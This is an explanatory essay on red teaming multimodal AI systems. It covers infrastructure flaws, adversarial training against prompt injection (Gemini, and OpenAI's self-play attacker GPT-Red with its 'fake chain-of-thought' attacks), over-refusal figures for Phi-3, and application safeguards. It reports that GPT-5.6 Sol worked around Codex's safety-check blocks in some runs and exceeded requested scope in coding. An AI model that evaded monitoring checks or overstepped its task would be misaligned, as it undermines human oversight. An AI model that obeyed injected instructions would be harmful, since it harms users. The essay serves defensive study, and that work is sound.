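Microsoft's red team found a flaw of this kind in an application that used generative AI to process video. The team scanned the application's services and found an outdated version of FFmpeg, an open-source program for handling sound and video. The old version allowed server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to send requests on their behalf. Internal systems that are closed to the public often accept requests from the company's own servers, so an attacker can use this flaw to reach them.

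The testers uploaded a specially made video playlist and checked the responses for details of internal resources. An attacker could have reached those resources and gained greater privileges. The application's developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access.

Any penetration tester would have recognized this attack. A vulnerability scanner, which compares installed components with a list of published flaws, would probably have flagged the old version of FFmpeg too. A team that judged only the model's answers would have missed the problem, because the model could have described every video accurately while FFmpeg exposed the network.

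A more serious flaw became public in February 2026 in vLLM, a program that many developers use to run language models. According to the US government's National Vulnerability Database, an invalid image triggered an error message that revealed an address in the server's memory. Operating systems place data at random addresses so that intruders can't find it, but the leak reduced the number of guesses from 4 billion to about eight. An attacker could then exploit a second flaw, in a JPEG 2000 image decoder, to run code on the server. The software company Red Hat rates the vLLM flaw critical in its notice, *CVE-2026-22778*, because the attacker needs neither a login nor any action by a user.

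This multi-step attack uses an image but doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. Fuzzing is well suited to finding the decoder flaw because fuzzers routinely send malformed images. The memory leak is easier to miss because it doesn't crash the server.

LMDeploy, a toolkit from Shanghai AI Laboratory for running vision-language models, had the same type of flaw as Microsoft's video application. If a request contained an image's web address, the server fetched the image without checking whether the address led into the private network. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports that someone attacked one of the security company's decoy servers 12 hours and 31 minutes after the flaw appeared on GitHub's main advisory page. During an eight-minute session, the attacker used the image loader to probe for cloud credentials and internal databases.

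The attacker switched between two models, and Sysdig suggests this was because some models refuse suspicious inputs. But the server fetched the address before the model received anything, so a refusal would not have stopped the request.

The Hacker News' *LMDeploy CVE-2026-33626 Flaw Exploited* (2026) reports active exploitation within 13 hours of disclosure. But the only attack Sysdig describes hit a decoy, about three and a half days after LMDeploy's developers published their own notice. That is still a short time for a company that scans its servers monthly.

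Conventional tests can also miss flaws outside the model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* cites an attack on GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot that reconstructed encrypted answers from the lengths of their tokens. The leak came from the way the services transmitted their answers, so retraining the model would not have helped. A scanner that checks for published flaws would not have found the leak before researchers described it.

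### Why Microsoft tests for both

In 2021, Microsoft's red team still concentrated on application security. It now looks for both old and new kinds of weakness because, in its experience, attacks on complete systems often work best. Testers who attack only the model will miss flaws in databases, filters and cloud services, and a jailbreak that works on the model alone may fail in the finished product. One attack chain extracted private user data by combining prompt injections with ordinary code.

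The team also assumes that a model given untrusted input may produce any output, including any private information in that input. If so, ordinary software has to limit the damage, and a flaw in that software matters more than it would if the model were reliable.

The table summarizes how likely each method is to find each kind of flaw. These are judgments based on how the methods work, not measured detection rates.

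| Kind of flaw | Code or vulnerability scan | Fuzzing | Penetration test | Red teaming of model behaviour only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model obeys instructions in an image | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Possible if in scope | Likely |
| Permitted actions add up to harm | Can flag excessive permissions | Very unlikely | Possible | Likely if the test includes tools |
| One login method has weaker checks | Possible if a check is missing | Unlikely | Likely | Possible |
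| Harmful answer in only some runs | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Possible with repetition | Likely with repetition |
| Outdated media component | Likely | Possible | Likely | Very unlikely |
| Unknown flaw in an image decoder | Possible | Likely | Possible | Very unlikely |

No published study appears to have run both kinds of test on one multimodal system and compared the results, so IBM's claim rests on individual cases. Sinha and colleagues' comparison of published papers is the closest evidence, but it counts what researchers reported doing, not the flaws each method found. Microsoft's paper on its own exercises doesn't report how many of the flaws a conventional test would have missed. A proper study would assign one team to each method, give both the same application, time and budget, and count the flaws that only one team found.

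The cases support a narrower claim than IBM's. Code scans and fuzzers will usually miss weaknesses in a model's behaviour, but a penetration tester with the right training and permission to attack the model may find them.

### Criticism of AI red teaming

The results of red teaming also depend on how people define it. *How to Improve AI Red Teaming*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes red teaming as fairly mature in cybersecurity but "fuzzier" in AI. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) favours red teaming by the public but acknowledges that the field "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation". Under such a loose definition, a company could run a few hundred stock prompts and truthfully say it had red teamed its model.

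*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) proposes questions that would make such announcements easier to judge. Organizers would have to state what they are testing, which safeguards it already has, which threat model and vulnerability they are investigating, and what counts as success. Outsiders could then tell what the exercise covered, though the answers wouldn't guarantee that it was a good one.

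Another complaint is that researchers study unrealistic attacks. In a 2025 position paper, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI argue that research on red teaming language models, as a whole, has the wrong priorities. Much of it looks for a single message that defeats a chatbot, although such attacks are easier to filter than ones that develop over a long conversation. Some attacks require unlimited attempts, although a real service could ban the user. Tests that use synthetic speech on voice products leave out interruptions, background noise and conversations between several people. This criticism applies to the audio tests by Kumar and colleagues, which used a speech generator.

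They also argue that an attacker who has a model's weights can usually remove its safeguards with a little extra training, and so doesn't need an elaborate jailbreak. That is a good argument against putting much effort into images computed to jailbreak open models. It doesn't apply to indirect prompt injection, because the attacker can't retrain the copy of the model the victim is using.

Wang and colleagues want teams to test products against a written statement of what each product must not do. This would make success easier to define, but a company could write a lenient statement and pass its own test. They partly address this by asking testers to look for harms that the statement omits. They also acknowledge that a product-based approach may miss AI's risks to society, for which researchers might need a common standard of harm.

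Critics also suspect that red teaming serves mainly to reassure the public. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) reports that some people consider it essential to responsible development and others call it "security theater" that hides reckless releases. Majumdar and colleagues argue that an exercise is just a performance unless the organization tracks and fixes the problems, then checks that the fixes haven't caused new problems.

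Security researchers have been blunter in the first *Hackers' Almanack* from DEF CON, the hacker conference, which has a chapter called "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". It appeared in February 2025, when governments were urging AI companies to rely on red teaming, according to Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025). The chapter's main complaint is that many impressive hacks have not made AI systems secure.

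Sven Cattell, who had run two large public exercises at the conference, argues in the chapter that testers can't identify a flaw unless the developer has said what the model is supposed to do, and that developers' documentation is too fragmented to show this. He adds that "red teaming" a model has mostly come to mean running evaluations, which look for known problems. No company can test every input, so he wants permanent programmes through which outsiders can report unexpected flaws, as they do for ordinary software. Nearly 500 people took part in his 2024 event, and 48 of them shared $7,850 in rewards.

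This criticism is weaker for a finished application with a clear purpose than for a general-purpose chatbot, which has no equally obvious standard for what counts as a failure. The bank in the trading example knows that its application should not recommend a share based on an invented takeover story, so its testers can recognize a failure.

Practitioners accept part of the criticism. Microsoft's team acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether red teaming works, and offers its cases partly as a reply. It claims only that repeated testing and repair can make attacks more expensive, not that testing can make a system safe. Cattell similarly wants successful attacks to be expensive and short-lived. In *DEF CON 33*, an article for the security company HackerOne, Bozdemir reports that by the 2025 conference speakers had moved on from defining AI red teaming to making it repeatable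 and relevant to real risks. HackerOne has a commercial interest in the practice, and a change in what speakers discuss doesn't show that the exercises have improved.

Sinha and colleagues would address the criticism by merging AI red teaming with the older security profession, which already has realistic threat models, rules of engagement and procedures for reporting flaws. They cite a case in which researchers told OpenAI about a method for extracting a model's training data. OpenAI fixed the weakness, but Google later released models with the same one. A shared reporting system might have prevented this.

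The argument for joint AI and security teams is stronger for multimodal applications, because the same uploaded image can exploit a flaw in the decoder or carry an instruction to the model. Opponents of a merger want separate reporting centres and reward programmes for AI, because they fear that security procedures would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. They have a point about harms such as bias or bad advice to a distressed user, which penetration testers have little experience judging.

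## Training the model on the attacks that were found

Once a red team has shown that an attack works, the developer can change the model, the software around it, or both. The usual way to change the model is adversarial training, which means training it on attacks so that it learns to resist them. Because the change is in the model itself, it protects every product built on that model. But a developer can train only on attacks it already has or can generate, and attackers can try others. The value of the training therefore depends on how well the model resists attacks it wasn't trained on.

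### From a finding to training data

Suppose testers find that an email assistant forwards private messages when a picture in an incoming email contains instructions to do so. They first reproduce the attack and save everything the model received, including the system prompt, the resized picture and the output of every tool. Training on a single example might teach the model only to distrust that picture, so the team varies the wording, the layout, the tool that delivers the picture and the attacker's goal.

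Each example also needs to include the correct behaviour, which here is to summarize the email and forward nothing. The team adds harmless cases that resemble the attack, such as a user who wants a message forwarded, so that the assistant doesn't learn to stop working whenever it sees an unusual image.

Developers mainly use two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply the correct response, and training adjusts the model's weights to make that response more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning doesn't require developers to write correct responses, but a bad scoring rule will reinforce the wrong behaviour.

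The testers then attack the new version. If the original attack still works, the training has failed. Even a model that resists it may have learned to resist only similar attacks, so the testers also need attacks that weren't used in the training.

Some findings are poorly suited to training. In the trading example, the application can't determine from the text alone whether a takeover story is true. Training could make it more cautious about unconfirmed stories, but checking where the story came from would probably be more reliable.

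### Microsoft's rounds on Phi-3

Microsoft used an early form of this process on Phi-3, a family of language models. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes a "break-fix" cycle of five stages. The training team assembled safety examples, trained the model on them and ran automated tests to choose a candidate. Microsoft's AI Red Team then attacked the candidate, and the training team used the weaknesses found to guide its choice of examples for the next round. Microsoft reports that several rounds fixed many more problems than one round of training typically can.

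The red team worked independently of the training team and imitated two kinds of user. The low-skilled user simply asked for harmful content, either in one message or in a longer conversation conducted by GPT-4. The intermediate user tried public jailbreaks and simple encodings, or led the model gradually from harmless questions to harmful ones.

After several rounds, the models produced on average 75% less harmful content in response to prompts the red team had used. This is a large improvement, but findings from the same red team had guided the training. The test therefore shows that the models had learned from the attacks, but it is weak evidence of how they would respond to attacks the team hadn't tried.

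The models also refused many harmless requests. On XSTest, a public set of safe and unsafe prompts, Phi-3-medium refused 79.0% of the unsafe prompts and 12.4% of the safe ones. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 refused 81.5% and 2.4%, respectively. Microsoft describes Llama 3 as slightly better, but this understates the difference, since Phi-3-medium refused about five times as many safe prompts.

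Later in 2024, the red team tested Phi-3.5-MoE, a successor to Phi-3. It resisted well-known jailbreaks, but role-play over several messages got it to produce violent content, fake news and hate speech. Dheekonda and colleagues, whose company sells automated red teaming, cite the Phi-3 work as evidence that models remain vulnerable to new techniques after repeated training. However, Microsoft's testers had already used long conversations against Phi-3, so that technique was not new to them.

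### Gemini and the fixed test

Google DeepMind automated much more of the cycle when it trained Gemini 2.5 to resist indirect prompt injection. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which a user asks Gemini to summarize an email or a calendar invitation. The attacker's text inside it is meant to make Gemini send out a private detail from earlier in the conversation, such as a passport number. The attacker doesn't know what the conversation contains, so the same text has to work in many conversations.

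Shi and colleagues generated varied conversations with different tools and secrets. They then used three automatic search methods to find attacks that worked, and had a language model expand these into thousands more. To get correct responses, they warned Gemini in the prompt not to disclose private information and kept the responses in which it resisted the attack. Another model, which couldn't see the attacker's text, removed any responses that didn't fit the user's request. Google trained Gemini on the remaining responses, which taught it to behave the same way without the warning. Google also used reinforcement learning.

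The training data included attacks that misused the email tool but none that misused the calendar tool. This table gives the share of test conversations in which the best attack text obtained the passport number:

| Search method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP: a model proposes many attacks and develops the most promising | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
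| Actor-Critic: one model writes attacks and another suggests improvements | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search: random tokens added to a plain request | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The attack success rate fell by an average of 47 percentage points, which Shi and colleagues call a reduction of about 47%. About 60% of that fall comes from Beam Search, whose gibberish Gemini 2.5 learned to ignore almost completely. Attacks in readable language worked much better. TAP's best calendar attack succeeded in nearly every conversation, and TAP found it with half as many queries as it had needed against Gemini 2.0. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability offset some of the training's effect, because a model that is better at following instructions may also be better at following an attacker's.

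Before these tests, the researchers had tried Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The prompts used five tools absent from the training data. The attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%, so resistance to old attacks carried over to new tools. The researchers acknowledge that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's resistance if they had stopped there. An attacker who can practise on Gemini 2.5 can develop new attacks against it.

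Google found no noticeable loss of ability on ordinary tasks after adversarial training, which counts against a common belief that such training always makes models less useful. However, its tests used mostly text, and each attack needed only one extra action from the model.

### Why a fixed set of attacks is not enough

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The attacks were adaptive, meaning that a person or program tried an attack on the defended system, used the result to improve the attack, and tried again.

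Three of the 12 defences relied on adversarial training. One was Meta SecAlign, the model that followed injected instructions in about half of RedTeamCUA's high-risk cases. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, but an adaptive search raised this to 96%. StruQ, which also defends against injection, failed in every case tested, and Circuit Breakers, which defends against jailbreaks, failed on all of the HarmBench requests. The successful attacks on these defences often imitated the developer's instructions.

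Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much an attacker would have to spend. A defence that fails this test may still stop casual attackers. But the researchers argue that a few days of computing time isn't a serious barrier, and Google's attacks on the undefended Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10 each.

Training on a fixed set fails for a reason that is easier to see in mathematical form. Ideally, the developer would solve this problem:

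minimize over *w* the average over *t* of [ max over *a* in *A* of *L*(*w*, *t*, *a*) ]

In this formula, *w* is the model's weights, *t* is a user's task, and *A* is the set of attacks the threat model allows. The loss *L* is high when the model follows attack *a* or fails to complete the task. The inner maximum finds the attack with the highest loss for the current model, and the outer step changes the weights to lower that loss.

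A developer who trains on a fixed set of attacks finds the strongest ones only once, against an earlier version of the model. As the weights change, those attacks become less effective and others become the strongest, but the model is never trained on the new ones. Developers can address this by searching for new attacks throughout training. Nasr and colleagues report that only this approach has given image classifiers meaningful protection, and only against the kinds of attack included in the search.

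Searching for attacks is harder with language models because words can't be adjusted gradually as pixels can, and a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. In 2026, OpenAI addressed this by training a model to do the search.

### GPT-Red: an attacker that trains with its targets

GPT-Red is a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI trained to attack other models and keeps for internal use. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report that the training took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 products. They call it the largest published safety training run of its kind. The paper, which Nasr co-wrote, cites *The Attacker Moves Second* as a reason small sets of attacks aren't enough.

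#### What the attacker may do

For indirect injections, GPT-Red is allowed to change one tool response, such as a search result, or a few unprivileged files, such as a market report that the target has downloaded. It is not allowed to change privileged files, such as the one where a user keeps standing instructions for a coding agent. Its goals include stealing invented private data, running untrusted code and deleting a directory.

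GPT-Red usually receives the user's latest message and the original text that it will alter. It can also try attacks on the target a limited number of times and revise them. With the same number of queries, an attacker that revises its attack after each result succeeds more often than one that makes independent guesses.

GPT-Red has some advantages that ordinary attackers would lack. It sometimes receives a full record of what the target did, and often the probabilities the target assigned to its tokens. These advantages are useful in training, where the aim is to find as many weaknesses as possible, but they make GPT-Red's success rates a poor estimate of how often ordinary attackers would succeed.

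#### The self-play loop

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which attacker and targets improve by competing. Each round has seven steps:

1. The training software picks a task, with its conversation and files, and one of several target models.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and gives GPT-Red a goal, along with the information the threat model allows.
3. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the target and revises it. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits a final version, and the software discards the practice runs.
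4. Programs and language models check that the attack follows the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The software inserts the attack into the target's task and lets the target continue from there.
6. It scores both sides. GPT-Red earns a reward if a valid attack achieves its goal, and the target earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker and the target, and another round begins.

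The validity check stops the attacker from rewriting the user's request, which would let it win easily without revealing a real weakness. The reward for finishing the task discourages the target from resisting attacks by ignoring everything it reads.

In a smaller experiment, the attacker's success rose when it found a new method and fell as the target learned to resist it. Early on, the attacker made simple attempts to override the system prompt. Later it developed what Wallace and colleagues call "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, in which the planted text imitates the target's private reasoning so that the target treats the attacker's plan as its own.

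#### Why there are several targets

When OpenAI ran self-play with only one target, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. This can earn rewards against a single target, but it produces repetitive training data. Targets with different strengths force the attacker to find each one's weaknesses.

Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine models whose weights stayed fixed. They tried the attacks that had worked on each model against the other eight. Many didn't transfer, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each target. In another experiment, they trained an attacker without letting its target improve, and it did worse against models it hadn't trained on.

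A smaller GPT-5 model became more resistant to attacks when it was trained against an attacker that was also learning than when it was trained against one with fixed weights, even if the fixed-weight attacker could revise its attacks. This comparison is the best evidence that self-play itself helps, because successive OpenAI products differ in many other ways.

#### Attacks made of pictures

OpenAI also built environments in which the attack must be an image. GPT-Red can use an image generator and revise the image's layout and text, but must submit only the finished image.

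One group of environments uses screenshots to train computer-use agents. GPT-Red can alter only a region of the page that the environment marks in advance, such as a banner advertisement or a block of user comments. This limit matches what an advertiser or commenter could do on a real site.

In the other group, the target searches the web or retrieves documents. GPT-Red can add a picture to the results, such as a poster or map that seems relevant, or replace one already there. A replacement has to keep the facts and figures the target needs to answer the user, because otherwise the target would fail at its task even if it ignored the attack. In one example, GPT-Red made a convincing coffee-shop receipt with a false web address for sending out data.

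These environments include attacks in which an image leads to a harmful action, which the jailbreak studies discussed earlier left out. The receipt shows that GPT-Red can make a plausible picture, but Wallace and colleagues give no separate success rate for picture attacks, either for GPT-Red or for the models trained to resist it. They also acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on multimodal environments, attacks over several turns and jailbreaks than on other attacks.

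### How well GPT-Red attacks

Inside OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues rebuilt scenarios from the 2025 indirect-injection competition and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1. *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the work, reports success in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write an attack without testing it, and much better when it could query the target.

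Nasr and colleagues had found the reverse a year earlier. People succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios, and an automatic search succeeded in 69% of them. Both results can be true, because Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as a success if any of their human attackers succeeded, whereas Wallace and colleagues say they compared average success rates. GPT-Red is probably also a much better attacker than the 2025 search. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

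GPT-Red also attacked a real product, an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. This single case shows that attacks developed in a simulation can work outside it.

### What GPT-5.6 learned

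OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate injections for training GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026. The following results show the share of attacks the model resisted when tested without the product's other defences.

| Test | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | 95.9% (GPT-5.1: 5.2%) |
| GPT-Red's direct injections, written in the user's own message | 99.95% |
| Known attacks through search and function calls | 91.0% (GPT-5.1: 42.3%) |
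| New attacks by GPT-Red in the rebuilt competition | more than 96% of attempts |
| Human attacks saved from the 2025 competition | 100% |
| Attacks, datasets and a whole field of work held out of training | from just over 50% to 89% |

The figures for search and function calls come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and describe Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. Terra, a cheaper model, did slightly better at 94.6%. The card also reports a test of known attacks through connectors to outside services. Sol scored 100% on it, but GPT-5.2 had already scored 97.1%, so the test is now too easy to reveal much about new models.

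GPT-5.6 improved most on fake chain-of-thought attacks, but OpenAI collected the test attacks from an attacker that specialized in this method. The result therefore shows that GPT-5.6 learned to resist a known and very effective class of attack. GPT-5.1 is a useful baseline because it came before OpenAI began training its products on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors.

In the rebuilt competition, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1 and in less than 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6. These figures can't be compared directly because the first is a share of scenarios and the second is a share of attempts. Wallace and colleagues also report that the success rate per attempt fell steadily from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6, which is better evidence of progress. They add that these rates are higher than real attackers would achieve, because the tests leave out the product's other defences.

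OpenAI says that GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities didn't get worse and that the model doesn't resist attacks merely by refusing more requests. The announcement includes no figures for either claim.

### General resistance or familiar attacks?

The held-out tests in the last row of the table best show how the model handles new attacks. OpenAI sorted some of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all the tasks in which an agent writes and runs code. GPT-5.6 became more resistant to these held-out attacks during training although it never trained on them, so it must have learned something more general than how to recognize specific texts.

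But resistance of 50% to 89% is far below 99.95%. The held-out attacks were unusually strong, so the gap reflects their strength as well as their novelty. Even so, a developer who quoted only the highest figure would give customers the wrong impression.

The perfect score against human attacks is weaker evidence than it looks. People wrote those attacks in 2025 for older models, and Gemini 2.5 also did well against attacks written for its predecessor. Attacks from people who could practise on GPT-5.6 would be a harder test. GPT-Red did practise on GPT-5.6 in the rebuilt competition, but GPT-5.6 had already been trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so their style was not new to it.

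OpenAI also trained GPT-Red and GPT-5.6 differently. In self-play, the attacker keeps adapting to its targets, but according to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red had finished training before it generated the attacks for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 therefore seems to have learned from a very large and varied set of attacks by an attacker that was no longer being trained, which is only part of what Nasr and colleagues recommend. OpenAI plans to train a stronger attacker against each new model, which would bring the process closer to a continuous search.

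Resistance to injections doesn't seem to have made GPT-5.6 much harder to jailbreak. In OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test, Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. This is unsurprising, since a model can learn to distrust instructions in a web page without getting better at recognizing a harmful request from its user.

Training on these attacks also does not restrain a model that does harm without an attacker. The system card reports that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users had asked for in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the July attack on Hugging Face without being misled by an outsider's instructions.

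The evidence is most limited for attacks through images. OpenAI's system card reports tests of whether GPT-5.6 gives disallowed answers to combinations of text and pictures, and finds that it performs about as well as its predecessors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the report on the August update, repeats this kind of test. Neither test measures whether an instruction in a screenshot can take control of an agent. Google left images, audio and video to future work.

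Another gap is attacks spread over several places, such as StepJack, which divides a harmful goal into innocent-looking instructions on several linked pages. GPT-Red usually has one tool response to work with, so its training doesn't cover such attacks. A model could become very good at spotting one hostile message and still follow a series of instructions that each look harmless.

A red team can design a held-out test around these gaps. New wording is the easiest thing to hold out, but it tests the model least. Google held out a tool but used the same search methods for training and testing. A harder test would use attackers whose work was not in the training data, let them practise on the new version, and include at least one method left out of training. For a product that reads images, the team should also report the rates for pictures and text separately, because a low overall rate could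 come mostly from the text.

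## Changing the application and deciding on release

Training can make a model less likely to follow a hidden instruction, but it can't guarantee that the model never will. So developers also change the software around the model to limit the damage a hijacked model can do. Fixing any one step of an attack chain can stop the attack. Qi and colleagues recommend controls throughout an agent's work, from filters on what it reads to permission checks on what it does.

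### Repairs for each step of an attack

Removing a permission is usually the most reliable repair. If an assistant only has to summarize email, the developer can give it a login that reads messages but can't send them. An attacker may still make the summary misleading, but no picture or wording can make the assistant forward a message, because the mail server will reject the request. However, users lose every feature that needed the permission. If they want the assistant to send mail, the developer can limit the recipients to people the user has written to before.

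An application can also limit how much influence retrieved content has. A weak method is to put markers around a web page and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. The model may ignore the markers, since they are only tokens like the rest of its input. A stronger design uses two models. One receives only the user's request and plans the tool calls. The other reads the untrusted page but has no tools, and ordinary software passes only its answer, such as a date or a price, into the plan. This prevents the page from adding steps to the plan, though it can still supply a false price.

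This design works for price comparisons but not for the tasks in RedTeamCUA. Users in those tasks asked the agent to follow installation instructions from the web, so the agent had to take its steps from the page.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) lists malicious sites, third-party frames and user-written content such as reviews as places where hidden instructions can appear. The browser can identify which site supplied each frame, information the model lacks, so it could keep an advertiser's frame away from the agent. This wouldn't work for a review, which comes from the shop's own server like the rest of the page. An agent that works from screenshots also can't tell frames apart, so the browser would have to blank out the suspect ones first.

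Filters on images and audio should examine exactly what the model will receive. The application should shrink a picture before scanning it, because some hidden messages appear only in the small copy. It can transcribe a recording and run the transcript through the filter for typed text, although this misses anything the transcription software doesn't recognize as speech.

Filters that extract text from pictures also miss puzzles without words. NVIDIA therefore recommends relying more on checks of what the model is about to do, especially before it runs code, opens files or changes a system. It also suggests limiting how quickly the agent can act and making its actions reversible. NVIDIA doesn't measure how well these controls work, but they suit a multimodal system because they apply to the agent's actions, whatever kind of input prompted them.

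OpenAI's Codex has such a check, called Auto-review. A second model examines certain commands that would run outside the sandbox and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. When OpenAI tested how its models respond to these blocks, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning effort tried to get around them in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of runs it exploited gaps in a badly configured version of the check. GPT-6 Astra never tried either. No attacker had hijacked these models, so a red team should also test whether an injected instruction can make an agent work around its own checks.

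An application can keep stolen data from reaching an attacker by refusing connections to any address that isn't on a short list and refusing to display links to other addresses. But a permitted service can still carry stolen data if the attacker has an account there, as the workplace chat did in RedTeamCUA. An agent meant for the open web can't be restricted to a short list of addresses.

### Asking the user first

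Many applications require the user's approval before a payment or a message to an outsider. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, a set of instructions that tell the model when to stop and ask. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it tested the policy in realistic workplace applications, including email, web browsing and sales software. This table gives the share of test runs with each unwanted outcome:

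| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy cut Sol's unauthorized transactions by about four fifths, but its unauthorized messages by only about a third. Even without the policy, Astra behaved much better than Sol, so the policy had less to prevent. It didn't reduce the rate at which Astra sent out data, perhaps because the model didn't classify those actions as needing approval.

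OpenAI made these tasks difficult with ambiguous requests, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. The results therefore mostly measure mistakes and may not hold against an attacker. A confirmation policy is also just text that the model should follow, so an injected instruction could cause the model to skip it. Ordinary software that holds every payment until the user approves it doesn't have this weakness.

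The application's code, rather than the model, should also write the approval request, so that it shows the actual recipient and amount of a payment. A hijacked model can label a payment to the attacker as a payment to the landlord. Frequent requests make an agent tedious to use, and the results for Operator with a compliant user showed that people who approve everything get little protection. It therefore makes sense to reserve confirmation for actions that could cause serious loss or are hard to reverse.

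### Before and after in Claude's products

Anthropic's browser extension gives Claude control of a user's web browser. Anthropic first offered it as a research preview, then attacked it again before a wider launch. Anthropic used an automated attacker that combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The rates are shares of the attacks each model encountered:

| Model | No safeguards | Safeguards in the preview | Safeguards at launch |
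|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The preview's safeguards had little effect, and the small change for Opus 4.5 could have been chance. The launch version's safeguards cut every model's attack success rate by at least 80%. Sonnet 4 with the launch safeguards was safer than Opus 4.5 with the preview safeguards, so the software around the model mattered more here than the choice of model. However, Anthropic designed both the attacks and the defences, and outside attackers may use techniques it did not anticipate.

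A later test of browser use had an even better result. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without safeguards and never in 129 scenarios with Auto Mode, which scans what Claude reads and blocks dangerous actions. The headline is too strong, because zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2% even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what the agent might encounter. Attackers will also study the safeguards once they know about them.

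Safeguards helped less when Claude operated a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reports that attackers with 200 attempts broke Claude Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so the improvement may rest on only three scenarios. Newer models have improved more than that without added safeguards, and 200 attempts broke Opus 5 in only one scenario. For coding, VentureBeat reports that safeguards reduced successful attempts against Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%.

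Safeguards can also block legitimate work. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Anthropic redirects most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8 and plans to give verified professionals broader access. Anthropic says its cyber filters are temporarily strict while it works to reduce false alarms. These filters address misuse by the user, but filters against injections involve the same trade-off.

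### One finding from report to closure

In the earlier email assistant example, a picture in an incoming email made the assistant forward private messages to a stranger. Suppose the attack works in 12 of 40 attempts. The red team's report includes everything the testers saved when they reproduced the attack. OWASP emphasizes reproducible findings in its manual, and the developer can't reliably fix the vulnerability if nobody else can reproduce the attack.

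The team rates the finding as severe because private data leaves the company, anyone can send the email, and the user doesn't have to click anything. A 30% success rate doesn't lower the rating to moderate, because the attacker can send another email. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a similar flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a specially written email could expose sensitive data without any action by the user. Microsoft has since patched it.

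The finding then needs one named owner, because the model's trainers, the engineers who built the mail feature and the security staff could each reasonably expect someone else to fix it. The mail engineers are the best choice here because they can fix the permission within days, while retraining the model might take months. The trainers receive the attack as a separate task.

The mail engineers change the software so that it holds any message to a new address until the user approves it, and shows the real address in the approval request. The red team retests the repair, since the engineers who made it are likely to test only the cases they had in mind. It first bypasses the model and sends the forbidden command straight to the mail software, as if the model were already hijacked. If the software sends the message without approval, the repair has failed, and the red team doesn't need to spend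 days designing new pictures.

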